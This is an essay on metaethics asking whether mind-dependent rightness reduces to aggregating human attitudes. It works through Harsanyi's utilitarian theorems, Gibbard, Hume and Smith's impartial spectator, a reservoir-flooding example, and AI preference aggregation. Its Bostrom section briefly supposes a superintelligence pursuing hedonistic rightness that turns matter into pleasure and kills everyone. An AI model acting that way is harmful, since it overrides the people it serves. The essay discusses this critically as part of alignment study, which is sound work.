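# Whether mind-dependent moral rightness reduces to aggregating human attitudes

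## Rightness that depends on attitudes, and what it would be to aggregate them

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are about and what, if anything, makes them true. One long-running dispute in metaethics is whether moral truths depend on minds. Moral realists hold that cruelty would be wrong whatever anybody thought or felt about it. Other philosophers hold that cruelty is wrong because people oppose it, or because they would oppose it under better conditions.

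Suppose moral realists are mistaken and rightness depends on people's attitudes. Those attitudes differ, so a theory of this kind seems to need some way of combining them, as elections, markets and opinion polls already do. One may then suspect that following mind-dependent rightness is nothing more than aggregating attitudes. This is the reduction claim, and it matters to anyone who would instruct a very capable AI to do what is right, because if the claim is true, the instruction might amount to telling the AI to run a poll.

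### What mind-dependence is

Mind-dependent rightness is moral rightness that holds because of attitudes, actual or idealized. An attitude is any state of being for or against something, such as a desire, a preference, an approval or a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the standard contrast between mind-dependent and mind-independent facts with a diamond worth, say, $1000. The diamond would still consist of carbon if everybody believed otherwise, but it would be worth more if everybody took it to be worth more. Traditional moral realism holds that the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's being carbon, while a theory of mind-dependent rightness holds that it is like the diamond's being worth $1000.

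In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The gods' love and piety go together on both answers, but the answers differ over which explains the other. A theory of mind-dependent rightness gives the second answer, with human attitudes in place of the gods' love. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) describes the opposing view, realism about value, as the claim that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

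Rightness may differ from the price of a diamond in one respect. The price depends on the attitudes people actually have, while many theories of rightness appeal to the attitudes people would have if they met some condition, such as being informed or impartial. If a theory includes such a condition, or filter, everyone alive can be wrong about what is right, because everyone alive may fail to meet it.

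Almost every moral theory lets rightness depend on minds in some way. Whether a shove was an assault depends on what the person meant to do, and whether a remark was cruel depends partly on whether it hurt. This sort of dependence does not count here, because otherwise moral realism would be false almost by definition, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises about the whole vocabulary of objectivity. A utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can be a realist, because on this view the duty to relieve pain holds whether or not anybody favors relieving it, even though pain exists only in minds. Street's wording is open to an objection here, since realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never took moral truths to be independent of the felt responses that make a sensation painful.

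Two other ways of rejecting realism leave no moral rightness to reduce to attitudes. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, as an atheist thinks of judgments about God. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments do not aim at truth; A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing is wrong" to saying "Stealing!" in a tone of disapproval. On the third view, that rightness is mind-dependent, some acts really are right and attitudes make them so.

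Dependence on attitudes also does not make rightness relative to a person or a culture. Someone could hold that different castes have different duties and that the universe is objectively arranged that way, which would be relativism without mind-dependence. The view that rightness is mind-dependent but not relative is more important for what follows. An ideal observer is an imagined judge, fully informed and impartial, whose reactions determine what is right. If there is one such judge for everyone, rightness depends on attitudes but does not vary between people or cultures.

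### Three kinds of attitude

A personal preference is what someone wants for themselves and those they care about, as when a woman on a crowded train wants the last free seat for her tired son. A moral attitude is approval or disapproval that a person holds from an impartial standpoint and would apply to anyone. For example, a passenger disapproves of healthy people taking seats meant for disabled travelers, and disapproves just as much when he does it himself. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes.

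One person can hold conflicting attitudes of different kinds. A shopkeeper may prefer a tax exemption for shops because it would save him money, and also think it unfair to everyone who has to make up the difference. He has not contradicted himself, because what he prefers and what he thinks is fair are different questions. The smoker's second-order desire need not be a moral one either, since she may care only about her lungs.

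An aggregation rule takes the attitudes of several people and returns one ranking or verdict, for instance by voting or by a weighted sum. This definition leaves open which kind of attitude to aggregate. Work on AI usually aggregates preferences. Stanford's *alignment 1*, a set of course slides, uses the label "preferentist alignment" for the assumption that preferences represent human values adequately. The slides contrast it with a proposal to align systems to normative standards that suit their social roles and that the affected parties negotiate. The preferentist assumption is open to question because a record of the shopkeeper's preferences would include the tax exemption but not his opinion of it.

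### Bostrom's proposals for a moral AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than any human, assuming that nobody can write out human values in full. One option is to have the machine carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. Another, which he calls moral rightness, is to have the machine do what is morally right and leave it to work out which actions those are. Humans understand right and wrong imperfectly, and perhaps understand the concept of rightness even less well, but a superintelligence could understand both better.

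Bostrom sees two advantages in this over extrapolated volition. The designers would no longer have to choose how much agreement among people the machine needs before it acts, how easily a majority may overrule a minority, or whose wishes count. And the machine would act rightly even if people's improved wishes turned out to be odious.

The drawback is that what is right might be terrible for us. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic consequentialism, on which an act is right if and only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever generates pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not the most efficient way to do that, so everybody would probably die. Bostrom therefore also describes a weaker version, moral permissibility, in which the machine takes the morally permissible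 action that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. If ethics consists of a few basic constraints, this leaves plenty of room for human wishes, but if only the best action is permissible, it leaves little or none.

Bostrom says he would be inclined to set the Milky Way aside for humans and animals and devote the remaining galaxies to pleasure, and that this is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, argues that it is not. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant, and reserving the Milky Way would prevent an enormous number of happier lives there. Haggstrom still shares Bostrom's preference. Both writers argue on the assumption that what is right can differ completely from what people want.

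Bostrom gives each proposal a fallback in case the moral truths it relies on do not exist, but the fallbacks apply under different conditions. Under moral rightness, the machine reverts to extrapolated volition or shuts itself down if it finds it probable enough that there are no suitable non-relative truths about what is right. Under moral permissibility, it shuts down if moral realism is false. Suppose that rightness is whatever a single ideal observer would approve. Truths about rightness are then non-relative, so the first machine keeps running, and its job is now to study attitudes. Realism in the traditional sense is false, so the second machine shuts down. It would keep running under the weaker sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls minimal realism, on which moral judgments aim at truth and some are true. Bostrom ends by telling the machine to follow the instruction's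 intended meaning, which leaves the machine to resolve the ambiguity. Haggstrom takes the proposal to be about what is objectively right, doubts that any such thing exists, and suggests a shutdown or some harmless default action in that case. A machine built on that reading would use this fallback even if rightness were mind-dependent.

If the machine does carry on, the advantages that Bostrom claimed for it look less secure. He observes in a note that ideal observer theory is an attempt to analyze moral rightness in terms much like those that define extrapolated volition. If some such analysis is correct, rightness itself depends on whose attitudes count, how they are filtered, and how disagreement is handled, which are the choices the designers hoped to avoid. The machine would have to discover the correct answers instead of the designers choosing them, and it is not obvious that correct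 answers exist.

### Three senses of "reduces to aggregation"

Someone who says that rightness reduces to aggregation may mean that the verdicts match, that the explanation is the same, or that the same procedure finds the answer.

A theory's verdicts match those of aggregation when some aggregation rule, applied to people's attitudes, selects as right exactly the acts that the theory selects. Without restrictions on the rule, this condition is too easy to meet. If a theory holds that attitudes alone settle what is right, it must give the same verdict in any two cases with the same attitudes, so some function from attitudes to verdicts exists. That function may be so contrived that nobody would recognize it as a way of combining views. An interesting claim about matching verdicts therefore has to name the rule and the attitudes that go into it.

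Sameness of explanation is a stronger condition, which requires that the act be right *because* the aggregate favors it. A candidate becomes mayor because she received the most votes, and the count doesn't track some prior fact about who is mayor. By contrast, the average of several hundred guesses at the number of beans in a jar may be very close to the true number, but the jar holds that number because somebody poured that many in.

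The jar also illustrates reduction in procedure without reduction in explanation. Averaging the guesses is a sensible way to find out how many beans there are, but the guesses don't affect the number. The opposite is also possible. Suppose that right acts are those that most people would favor if they were fully informed. A count of attitudes then explains why an act is right, but nobody can hold the vote because no one is fully informed. An AI would have to work out the result by reasoning about facts and human psychology instead of polling people.

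Even an engineer who mainly cares about verdicts and procedure has reason to ask whether a tally of people's present attitudes makes acts right or is only evidence of what is right. If the tally makes acts right, a system that persuades or manipulates enough people changes what is right. If it is only evidence, the system has made the evidence unreliable without changing what is right.

### The valley

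Five people live around a valley, and each has a welfare of 10, where welfare measures how well a person's life is going. They can flood the valley to make a reservoir or leave it alone. In the basic version of the case, they cannot compensate anyone who loses. Flooding would raise four of them to 12 and lower the fifth to 4.

| | Each of the four | The fifth person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
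| Leave the valley | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Flood the valley | 12 | 4 | 52 |

Each person prefers the option that is better for them, so preferences run 4 to 1 for flooding. Flooding also increases total welfare, because the four gain 8 units between them and the fifth loses 6. Counting preferences and adding up welfare give the same result here only because of the particular numbers. If flooding left the fifth person with 1 unit, total welfare would fall to 49, but the vote would still be 4 to 1.

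When asked what would be right, four of the five say that flooding the valley is wrong. Only one person loses by it, so at least three of the four objectors stand to gain. They want the reservoir but think it would be wrong to build it, much as the shopkeeper wants his exemption.

An AI that counts personal preferences floods the valley. An AI that follows hedonistic consequentialism also floods it, if welfare is the balance of pleasure over suffering, but for reasons unrelated to what anybody wants. An AI that follows people's moral judgments leaves the valley dry. This refutes the version of the reduction claim on which mind-dependent rightness must be a tally of personal preferences, because a theory that builds rightness out of moral attitudes depends on minds just as much and can give the opposite verdict here.

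The reduction claim still stands in its general form, because its defender can count moral judgments instead, and those are 4 to 1 against flooding.

Opponents can point out that the objectors would presumably say that flooding takes too much from one person, and that none would say it is wrong because four people out of five think so. But the objectors' reasons do not settle what makes flooding wrong. Voters rarely choose a candidate because she will get the most votes, yet getting the most votes still makes her mayor. Opponents need to explain how moral attitudes make flooding wrong other than by outnumbering the attitudes on the other side. They also need to account for the one person who sees nothing wrong with the reservoir. On a simple count, that person is mistaken because the four others disagree. Without the count, opponents must find some other fault in the judgment or accept that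 there may be none.

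## The view that mind-dependent rightness is a sum of utilities

If moral judgments are counted, the one person who sees nothing wrong with flooding the valley is outvoted. In the 1950s John Harsanyi, an economist who later shared a Nobel Prize, developed an argument that implies this person is probably right. He argued that the moral judgment of an impartial and rational person already adds up everybody's preferences. An AI that adds up the preferences correctly would therefore learn nothing more by asking people what they think is right. Harsanyi was defending utilitarianism, not a thesis in metaethics, but his theorems are the strongest argument available for the reduction claim.

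Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical preferences. Her subjective preferences are her actual preferences, whatever their basis, and they usually favor herself and the people close to her. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she judges impersonally, which may be rare. For example, a shopkeeper's wish for a tax exemption is a subjective preference, while his opinion that the exemption is unfair is an ethical one if he would hold it without knowing whether he was going to be a shopkeeper.

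When Harsanyi wrote *Cardinal Welfare*, economists had mostly given up on adding utilities. He concedes at the start that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of quantities that anyone could intuitively measure and compare had not survived criticism. Abram Bergson had suggested replacing that sum with a function that could take any mathematical form, which each person would choose according to his own values. Harsanyi wanted to show that anyone who accepts a few modest conditions has to add utilities.

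### Measuring preferences with gambles

Adding utilities requires numbers, which Harsanyi derived from choices among gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) illustrates his method with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with apples somewhere in between. If we assign bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts 0, and Ann doesn't care whether she gets an apple for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut, then the apple's utility is 0.8.

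The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** She can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of some third thing into two gambles does not change which of them she prefers.
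- **Continuity.** No outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The resulting scale is an expected-utility function, on which a gamble's utility is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. For example, suppose a strawberry is worth 0.4 to Ann. A coin toss between an apple and a strawberry is worth as much to her as a coin toss between an 80% and a 40% chance of a banana. That amounts to a 60% chance of a banana, so the coin toss has a utility of 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the information unchanged.

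The axioms are open to dispute, but Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called rationality postulates of this kind absolutely inescapable for policy decisions.

### The impartial observer theorem

The first theorem comes from a two-page paper Harsanyi published in 1953. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that he only sketched it there in a few lines. The full proof has four steps.

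1. To judge impartially between two outcomes is to judge as someone who has an equal chance of being each of the people involved. With *n* people, each outcome *x* becomes a gamble with *n* equally likely results: living in *x* as the first person, living in *x* as the second, and so on. Living as someone includes having that person's tastes.
2. The observer is rational, so these results have utilities for him. Write V(x, i) for his utility of living in *x* as person *i*. The value he gives to *x* is its expected utility, which is the average of V(x, i) over all *n* people.
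3. On the supposition that he will be person *i*, the observer ranks gambles exactly as person *i* does. His scale and that person's own scale, uᵢ, then represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in their unit and their zero. That means V(x, i) = aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive.
4. Put this into the average. The constants bᵢ are the same in every outcome, so they cancel whenever the observer compares two outcomes. If we choose the unit of each person's scale so that aᵢ is 1, he ranks outcomes by average utility.

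Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the condition in the third step the Principle of Acceptance. They observe that Harsanyi included nothing like it in his 1953 paper, hinted at it in a 1955 footnote, and stated it precisely only in 1977. The proof depends on this condition because, without it, an observer who loved opera could be rational and impartial while treating an evening at the opera as a benefit to people who hate it.

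If the welfare figures in the valley case are utilities on a single scale, leaving the valley alone gives the observer 10 whoever he turns out to be. Flooding it gives him a four in five chance of 12 and a one in five chance of 4, for an expected utility of 9.6 + 0.8 = 10.4, so he floods it. In the variant where the fifth person ends up with 1, the expected utility of flooding is only 9.8, so he leaves the valley alone even though four of the five would gain from flooding. This kind of aggregation is therefore not majority rule. For a fixed population, average and total utility rank the options the same way.

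Harsanyi could ask the four people who think that flooding is wrong whether they would take the gamble if they didn't know which of the five they were going to be. If they would, their objection does not express their ethical preferences, and perhaps it comes from picturing one neighbor's loss more vividly than four neighbors' gains. If they would refuse because the fifth person's place seems too awful to risk, then 4 is the wrong utility for that place, and any utility below 2 reverses the verdict. Either way, they have given no reason to stop adding utilities, though in the second case they have given a reason to correct one of them first.

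### The aggregation theorem

The second theorem, from 1955, does not use the imaginary observer. It assumes that each person's preferences and the social ranking of outcomes and gambles all satisfy the axioms, and that the social ranking respects unanimity. In Harsanyi's original version, this means that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking places them equally. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

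Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof can be sketched by finding the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Bob, like Ann, ranks bananas highest and coconuts lowest, and a strawberry is worth 0.6 to him. On the social scale, two bananas count as 1 and two coconuts as 0.

A fair coin could be used to give out fruit in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so neither of them cares which we use. The social ranking must then rank the two equally. Because it obeys expected-utility theory, the two have equal expected social utility. The halves cancel, and the outcome where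 both get coconuts contributes nothing. The social utility of apple-and-strawberry therefore equals the social utility of apple-and-coconut plus that of coconut-and-strawberry.

Each of these two parts concerns only one person. Bob gets a coconut either way, and Ann is indifferent between an apple and an 80% chance of a banana, so the social utility of apple-and-coconut is 0.8 times that of banana-and-coconut. By the same reasoning, the social utility of coconut-and-strawberry is 0.6 times that of coconut-and-banana. Ann's weight is the social utility of banana-and-coconut and Bob's is the social utility of coconut-and-banana, so the answer is 0.8 times Ann's weight plus 0.6 times Bob's, or 0.7 if each weight is one half.

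An egalitarian may prefer the first way of using the coin, because Ann and Bob then always end up equally well off. But neither Ann nor Bob prefers it, so the egalitarian's reason has to come from outside their preferences. Harsanyi meant the unanimity condition to exclude such reasons, which he described as "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values."

People who think that rightness depends on attitudes have a reason to accept this condition that realists lack. A realist can hold that one option is worse than another, even though everybody is indifferent between the two, because it destroys something beautiful that nobody cares about. But if rightness depends only on what people prefer, there is no basis for ranking either option above the other when everybody is indifferent.

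The theorem gives a second argument for flooding the valley. If the villagers drew lots to decide who suffers the loss, each would face a prospect worth 10.4 and prefer it to a certain 10. So if unanimous preferences should be respected, the lottery is better than leaving the valley dry. If it makes no moral difference who loses, the lottery's five results are equally good, and under expected-utility theory a gamble among equally good results is as good as any one of them. Flooding the valley with a known loser is therefore as good as the lottery, and so better than leaving the valley dry.

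The fruit proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind but, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, did not state it until 1992. Other proofs do not need it, although the weights may then not be unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking that violates the unanimity condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. This makes the theorem more useful in practice, since real institutions are unlikely to meet its conditions exactly.

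Harsanyi also endorsed a third argument, published by Marcus Fleming in 1952, that involves no gambles. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, then everyone else's situation has no bearing on which is better. With at least three people, one can take a small gain to Ann as the unit, find the gain to Bob that is exactly as good, then the next gain to Bob that is exactly as good, and so on up his scale and everyone else's. Because these comparisons hold whatever the others have, one can count each person's gains in these units and add the counts. Harsanyi held that critics of his case for utilitarianism would have to defeat all three arguments.

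### Weights and comparisons between people

The aggregation theorem does not determine the weights. In Harsanyi's original version they could be negative. A stronger unanimity condition, on which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, makes them all positive but not necessarily equal. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains why no theorem of this form could make them equal unless the scales of individual utility were already meaningful as quantities. If we double Ann's utilities, so that her banana scores 2 instead of 1, and halve her weight, every social comparison stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until Ann's and Bob's scales have a common unit.

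Equal weights therefore also require a common scale and a condition of impartiality. *Measure of Morality* (2025) uses the condition that exchanging people's utility levels leaves the social ranking unchanged. If Ann at 3 and Bob at 7 is exactly as good as Ann at 7 and Bob at 3, neither person can count for more than the other. In the valley, the fifth person's loss of 6 would outweigh the others' combined gain of 8 only if the fifth person had more than 4/3 the weight of each neighbor, which impartiality forbids.

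The common scale comes from the observer of the first theorem, whose preferences between living as Ann with a banana and living as Bob with a coconut fix the numbers aᵢ in the third step of the proof. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position. He also had a reply to those who doubt that there are facts for these comparisons to get right. A rational person who bets on a horse race acts as if he had assigned a probability to each horse, even if there is no objective probability to find. In the same way, a council that floods the valley acts as if it had compared the fifth person's loss with the others' gains. If its decisions satisfy the conditions of the theorem, they contain an implicit comparison, even if the council refuses to state it.

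Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from people's preferences between gambles need not measure how well their lives go. This is a problem for utilitarians, who want to add up welfare. It is less of a problem for the claim that rightness reduces to some combination of attitudes, because a preference between gambles is an attitude whether or not it tracks welfare.

### A sympathetic spectator and a fair agreement

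Two other philosophers reach a sum, or something close to it, from different starting points, though Rawls does so in order to reject it. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) explains the appeal of utilitarianism by imagining a spectator who is perfectly sympathetic, rational and informed. The spectator feels each person's desires as if they were his own, so he ends up with one large set of desires, many of them in conflict. He handles these conflicts as a sensible person handles conflicts among her own desires, for example when she puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache. He accepts the fifth villager's loss of 6 because he also feels the other four villagers' gains of 2 each, and the strength of his approval matches the net satisfaction.

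Rawls says that perfect altruists like the spectator reason as if they were certain to occupy every position, so they face no risk. This helps defenders of the reduction claim, because the argument no longer depends on how people should behave under uncertainty. Rawls himself thought the argument exposed utilitarianism's mistake, which is to apply a principle of choice that suits one person to a whole society.

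Allan Gibbard starts from agreement instead of sympathy. In his lectures *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2006), which he later revised as the book *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008), he asks how to live with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. He does not himself believe in mind-dependent rightness as defined here. He treats moral questions as questions about what to do and how to feel, and Lenman, in his review of the book, describes this as a view on which there are no moral facts, except perhaps in some deflated sense. Someone who thinks that attitudes make acts right can still borrow the argument.

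Gibbard adapts a case from Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton. Two canoes have capsized in rapids. A father on the bank can save either his own child, in the far canoe, or two children in the near canoe, who belong to another man. Suppose the two fathers had discussed this beforehand, when each was equally likely to be the one on the bank. If they agree that each should save his own, the man on the bank loses nobody and the absent man loses both his children. If they agree to save as many as possible, the man on the bank loses one child and the absent man loses none. The second agreement halves the number of children each can expect to lose, so both would choose it. If a father later objects that he should have saved his own child, we can reply, "You'd have agreed." Gibbard thinks this reply has moral force, and by Harsanyi's first theorem, the practices we can defend with it are the ones that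 maximize the total good.

Using the retort requires some idea of what a person's own good is, and Gibbard admits that we cannot simply infer this from people's preferences. In his example, Ida badly wants a big funeral, while Jay sees no value in one even on the supposition that he will be Ida. Behind a veil of ignorance, where neither knows which of the two they will turn out to be, they would choose different arrangements, so either arrangement faces an objection that the retort cannot answer.

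His third lecture therefore drops the notion of a person's good. Each person's *goal-scale* now represents everything she has reason to pursue under the agreed terms, including her children's safety and her consideration for other people. If people's goal-scales differ, then in some cases they will, by each acting on her own scale, produce a result that is worse on every scale than one they could have reached together. Terms that allow this are self-frustrating, and anybody could reasonably reject them. The solution is to agree on a common goal-scale.

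A graph for two people shows why such a weighted sum always exists. Each feasible prospect is a point, with its value on Ida's scale along one axis and its value on Jay's along the other. If probability mixtures of prospects are also feasible, the points fill a shape without dents. A prospect lies on the upper right edge of this shape if no feasible alternative is better for one person without being worse for the other. A straight line that touches the edge at that point fixes a pair of weights, and no feasible prospect has a higher weighted sum than this one.

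Gibbard says he has not shown that the common scale adds up the good of individuals. That would follow if the scale added up separate considerations, which he finds hard to doubt but cannot prove, and if every consideration mattered because of how it affected some particular person. But the people making the agreement might give weight to something impersonal, such as the diversity of species. He also assumes that everyone keeps the agreement. Still, he thinks Harsanyi has put the burden of proof on opponents of utilitarianism. Anyone who ranks social arrangements in a nonutilitarian way must violate a requirement of rationality, count some people for more than others, or rank one prospect above another that is better for everyone.

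### The theorem in work on AI

The same problem arises for anyone who builds a system to serve several people who want different things. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize four assumptions they find throughout research on aligning AI with human values. The first is that people roughly maximize a utility function, and the second is that a rational agent, including an AI, maximizes expected utility. These correspond to Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals and about the social ranking, with the AI's ranking in place of society's. The third is that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences. If the first two assumptions hold and the AI's ranking also respects unanimity, then by Harsanyi's theorem the aggregate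 must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Critch and Russell (2017) used the theorem in this way. They considered an AI that acts for several people and follows a policy that can't be made better for one of them without being made worse for another. If those people have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, the AI's policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. An engineer who accepts this still has to decide how to estimate the utilities and what weights to use, but not whether to add them.

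*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to an artificial agent that must combine several objectives into one. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) cites Harsanyi to justify using positive weighted sums of people's utilities, but then allows the weights to depend on the utilities themselves. That goes beyond his theorem, in which the weights are the same for every outcome.

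Critch and Russell's main result concerns what happens when the condition of shared beliefs fails. Suppose the villagers disagree about how much rain will fall, and therefore about how much a reservoir would be worth. Each would welcome an arrangement that gives more influence to whoever forecasts better, because each expects to be that person. If a policy cannot be changed to make one villager better off without making another worse off, as each judges by their own beliefs, then it must shift its weights over time toward the people whose predictions come true.

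## The view that rightness is what an impartial observer would approve

On this view, an act is right because a well-informed and impartial judge would approve of it. Philosophers were describing such judges about two centuries before Harsanyi, and some of those judges can decide that Ida wants her big funeral too much. Harsanyi's impartial observer cannot, because when he supposes that he will be Ida, he must rank gambles exactly as she does. Rightness on this view therefore depends on attitudes, but the judge may not have to add one person's preferences to another's.

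Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, explains the idea by comparing rightness with color. A red object can look orange in yellow light, but it is red because it would look red to normal observers in good light. In the same way, an act can seem hateful to biased or ignorant people and still be right, because impartial people who knew all the facts would favor it. The comparison is only partial, since a moral observer can judge an act from a full description without seeing it. Often there is nothing to see because the agent is still deciding.

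The observer needs some reason for favoring an act other than its being right. If acts are right because she favors them, and she favors them because they are right, the explanation is circular. So each theory has to say what moves her, and the answer largely determines whether she judges acts by adding something up across people. Francis Hutcheson, writing in the 1720s, thought that benevolence moves her. People naturally like others to be happy, so an impartial person most approves of the act that procures "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers." Hutcheson's observer therefore adds up people's happiness, not their preferences.

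### Hume's general point of view

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) starts from sympathy, meaning our tendency to catch other people's feelings. Sympathy alone would make us poor judges, because we feel it more strongly for people who are close to us. Hume observes that we may love a diligent servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, yet we do not say that the servant has the better character. We correct for our position, much as we correct for distance when judging an object's size. "We fix on some steady and general points of view" and place ourselves there in thought, whatever our actual situation. We set aside our own interests and consider how a person's character usually affects the people who deal with them.

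This correction changes whose feelings we sympathize with, but not what we do with those feelings. As Harman reads Hume, the thought of another person's pleasure is pleasant and the thought of their pain is painful. Impartial spectators have no personal stake, so only benevolence moves them, and Harman concludes that Hume's theory, like Hutcheson's, implies utilitarianism. The theory leans toward rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by the usual effects of acts of that sort, because thinking of an act brings its typical effects to mind. A spectator might therefore recall what usually happens when neighbors impose large losses on one another, and disapprove of flooding the valley even though this flood would raise total welfare. Whether he considers this flood alone or the usual effects of such acts, he is comparing amounts of pleasure and pain.

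### Smith's spectator and whether a feeling fits

Adam Smith's account of sympathy in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) differs from Hume's. Smith held that knowing what somebody feels is not enough to make us share the feeling. Harman's example is a man who is very upset over a scratched knee. We understand how upset he is without sharing his distress, because a scratch does not warrant it. Smith's spectator imagines himself in the man's circumstances and compares the reaction he imagines having with the man's actual reaction. If they match, the spectator sympathizes and approves.

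Smith calls this match propriety. He defines it as the "suitableness or unsuitableness" of a feeling to whatever causes it, and distinguishes it from the good or bad effects the feeling tends to produce. A feeling can be improper because it is too strong or too weak. We call excessive grief weakness and excessive resentment fury, and we call too little of either insensibility or want of spirit.

Suppose a whole town is furious because a newcomer has painted her front door yellow. The spectator decides that a yellow door should not make anyone angry, so he does not share the town's anger. He would decide the same if the town were ten times larger, since more angry people do not make the door any more offensive. In a plain weighted sum of preferences, a large enough town would outweigh the newcomer. The spectator therefore does not follow Harsanyi's Principle of Acceptance.

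The spectator can also feel more than anybody involved. Suppose the fifth villager has learned all his life to defer to his neighbors and accepts his loss without complaint. Smith's spectator may find this reaction too weak and feel resentment on his behalf. A tally of the villagers' attitudes would not include that resentment, because none of them feels it.

Smith is not entirely clear about what the spectator imagines. Early in the book, the spectator imagines how he himself would feel in another person's situation. Near the end, Smith writes that when he grieves with a man who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really that man. Ben-Moshe points out this difference in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, and it matters for aggregation. A spectator who took on another person's whole character would feel whatever that person feels and could never find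 it excessive, so he would be Harsanyi's observer. On Ben-Moshe's reading, the spectator considers each person's interests in the context of that person's perspective, but as an informed and impartial third party. Such a spectator can understand why the townspeople are angry about the door and still think they should calm down.

### The valley through Smith's spectator

Smith's spectator looks at the four villagers' gains of 2 and the fifth villager's loss of 6 "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with any of them. He considers the villagers one at a time. Each of the four mildly wants the reservoir, and the spectator can share that wish because it is in proportion to the small gain. He can also share the fifth villager's much stronger resentment at losing more than half of his welfare for their benefit, because the cause of that resentment is also much greater.

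The number of people has made no difference so far, because the spectator has examined each feeling separately. It could matter when he compares them. If he added up the feelings he shares, in proportion to the gains and losses behind them, the four wishes would come to 8 and the resentment to 6, and he would approve of the flood. But the idea of propriety does not require him to add. Smith holds that nobody may hurt another person for their own benefit, even if the benefit is much greater than the hurt. A poor man may not steal from a rich man, even if the money would help him far more than losing it would harm the rich man. Ben-Moshe cites this passage as evidence that the spectator is not a device for maximizing utility. Each of the four villagers wants to gain at the fifth's expense. If the spectator cannot go along with this in one of them, he has no more reason to go along with it in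 four.

Smith thinks numbers matter in some cases. He accepts that an army may execute a sentinel who falls asleep on watch, because the safety of a multitude comes before the life of one person, although he adds that the punishment always seems too severe. If the villagers needed the reservoir to avoid dying of thirst, the spectator might accept the fifth person's loss for a similar reason. His judgment would then depend on how many people are in danger, which is a fact about the situation, and not on how many want the reservoir. These numbers are often the same, but they differ in the town with the yellow door, where thousands are angry and nobody is in danger. A defender of the reduction claim can still say that putting a multitude before one person is a kind of adding. Smith gives no rule for when the many come first, so it is hard to say how close his view is to adding.

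The defender can argue more plausibly from how the spectator acquires his standards. Harman observes that Smith's spectator imagines how he would react among other people, and that people restrain or exaggerate their reactions to suit their company. His idea of a fitting reaction therefore drifts toward the conventional one. Ben-Moshe quotes Smith's remark that a degree of frugality that seems excessive in a Polish nobleman would seem extravagant in Amsterdam. If people in the region had flooded one another's fields for generations, a local spectator might think that the fifth person was making a fuss. What most people feel would then have influenced the verdict, even though nobody had counted their attitudes.

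Ben-Moshe limits the influence of custom by describing two stages. People first form a spectator who knows the facts and applies their own society's standards fairly. Among slaveholders, this spectator might consider the interests of everyone he counts as a person, but count only other slaveholders. A universal spectator then drops this restriction, because nothing about impartiality supports it. This rules out slavery, but it does not obviously determine how much resentment a loss of 6 deserves, and custom may settle questions of that kind.

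### Firth's ideal observer

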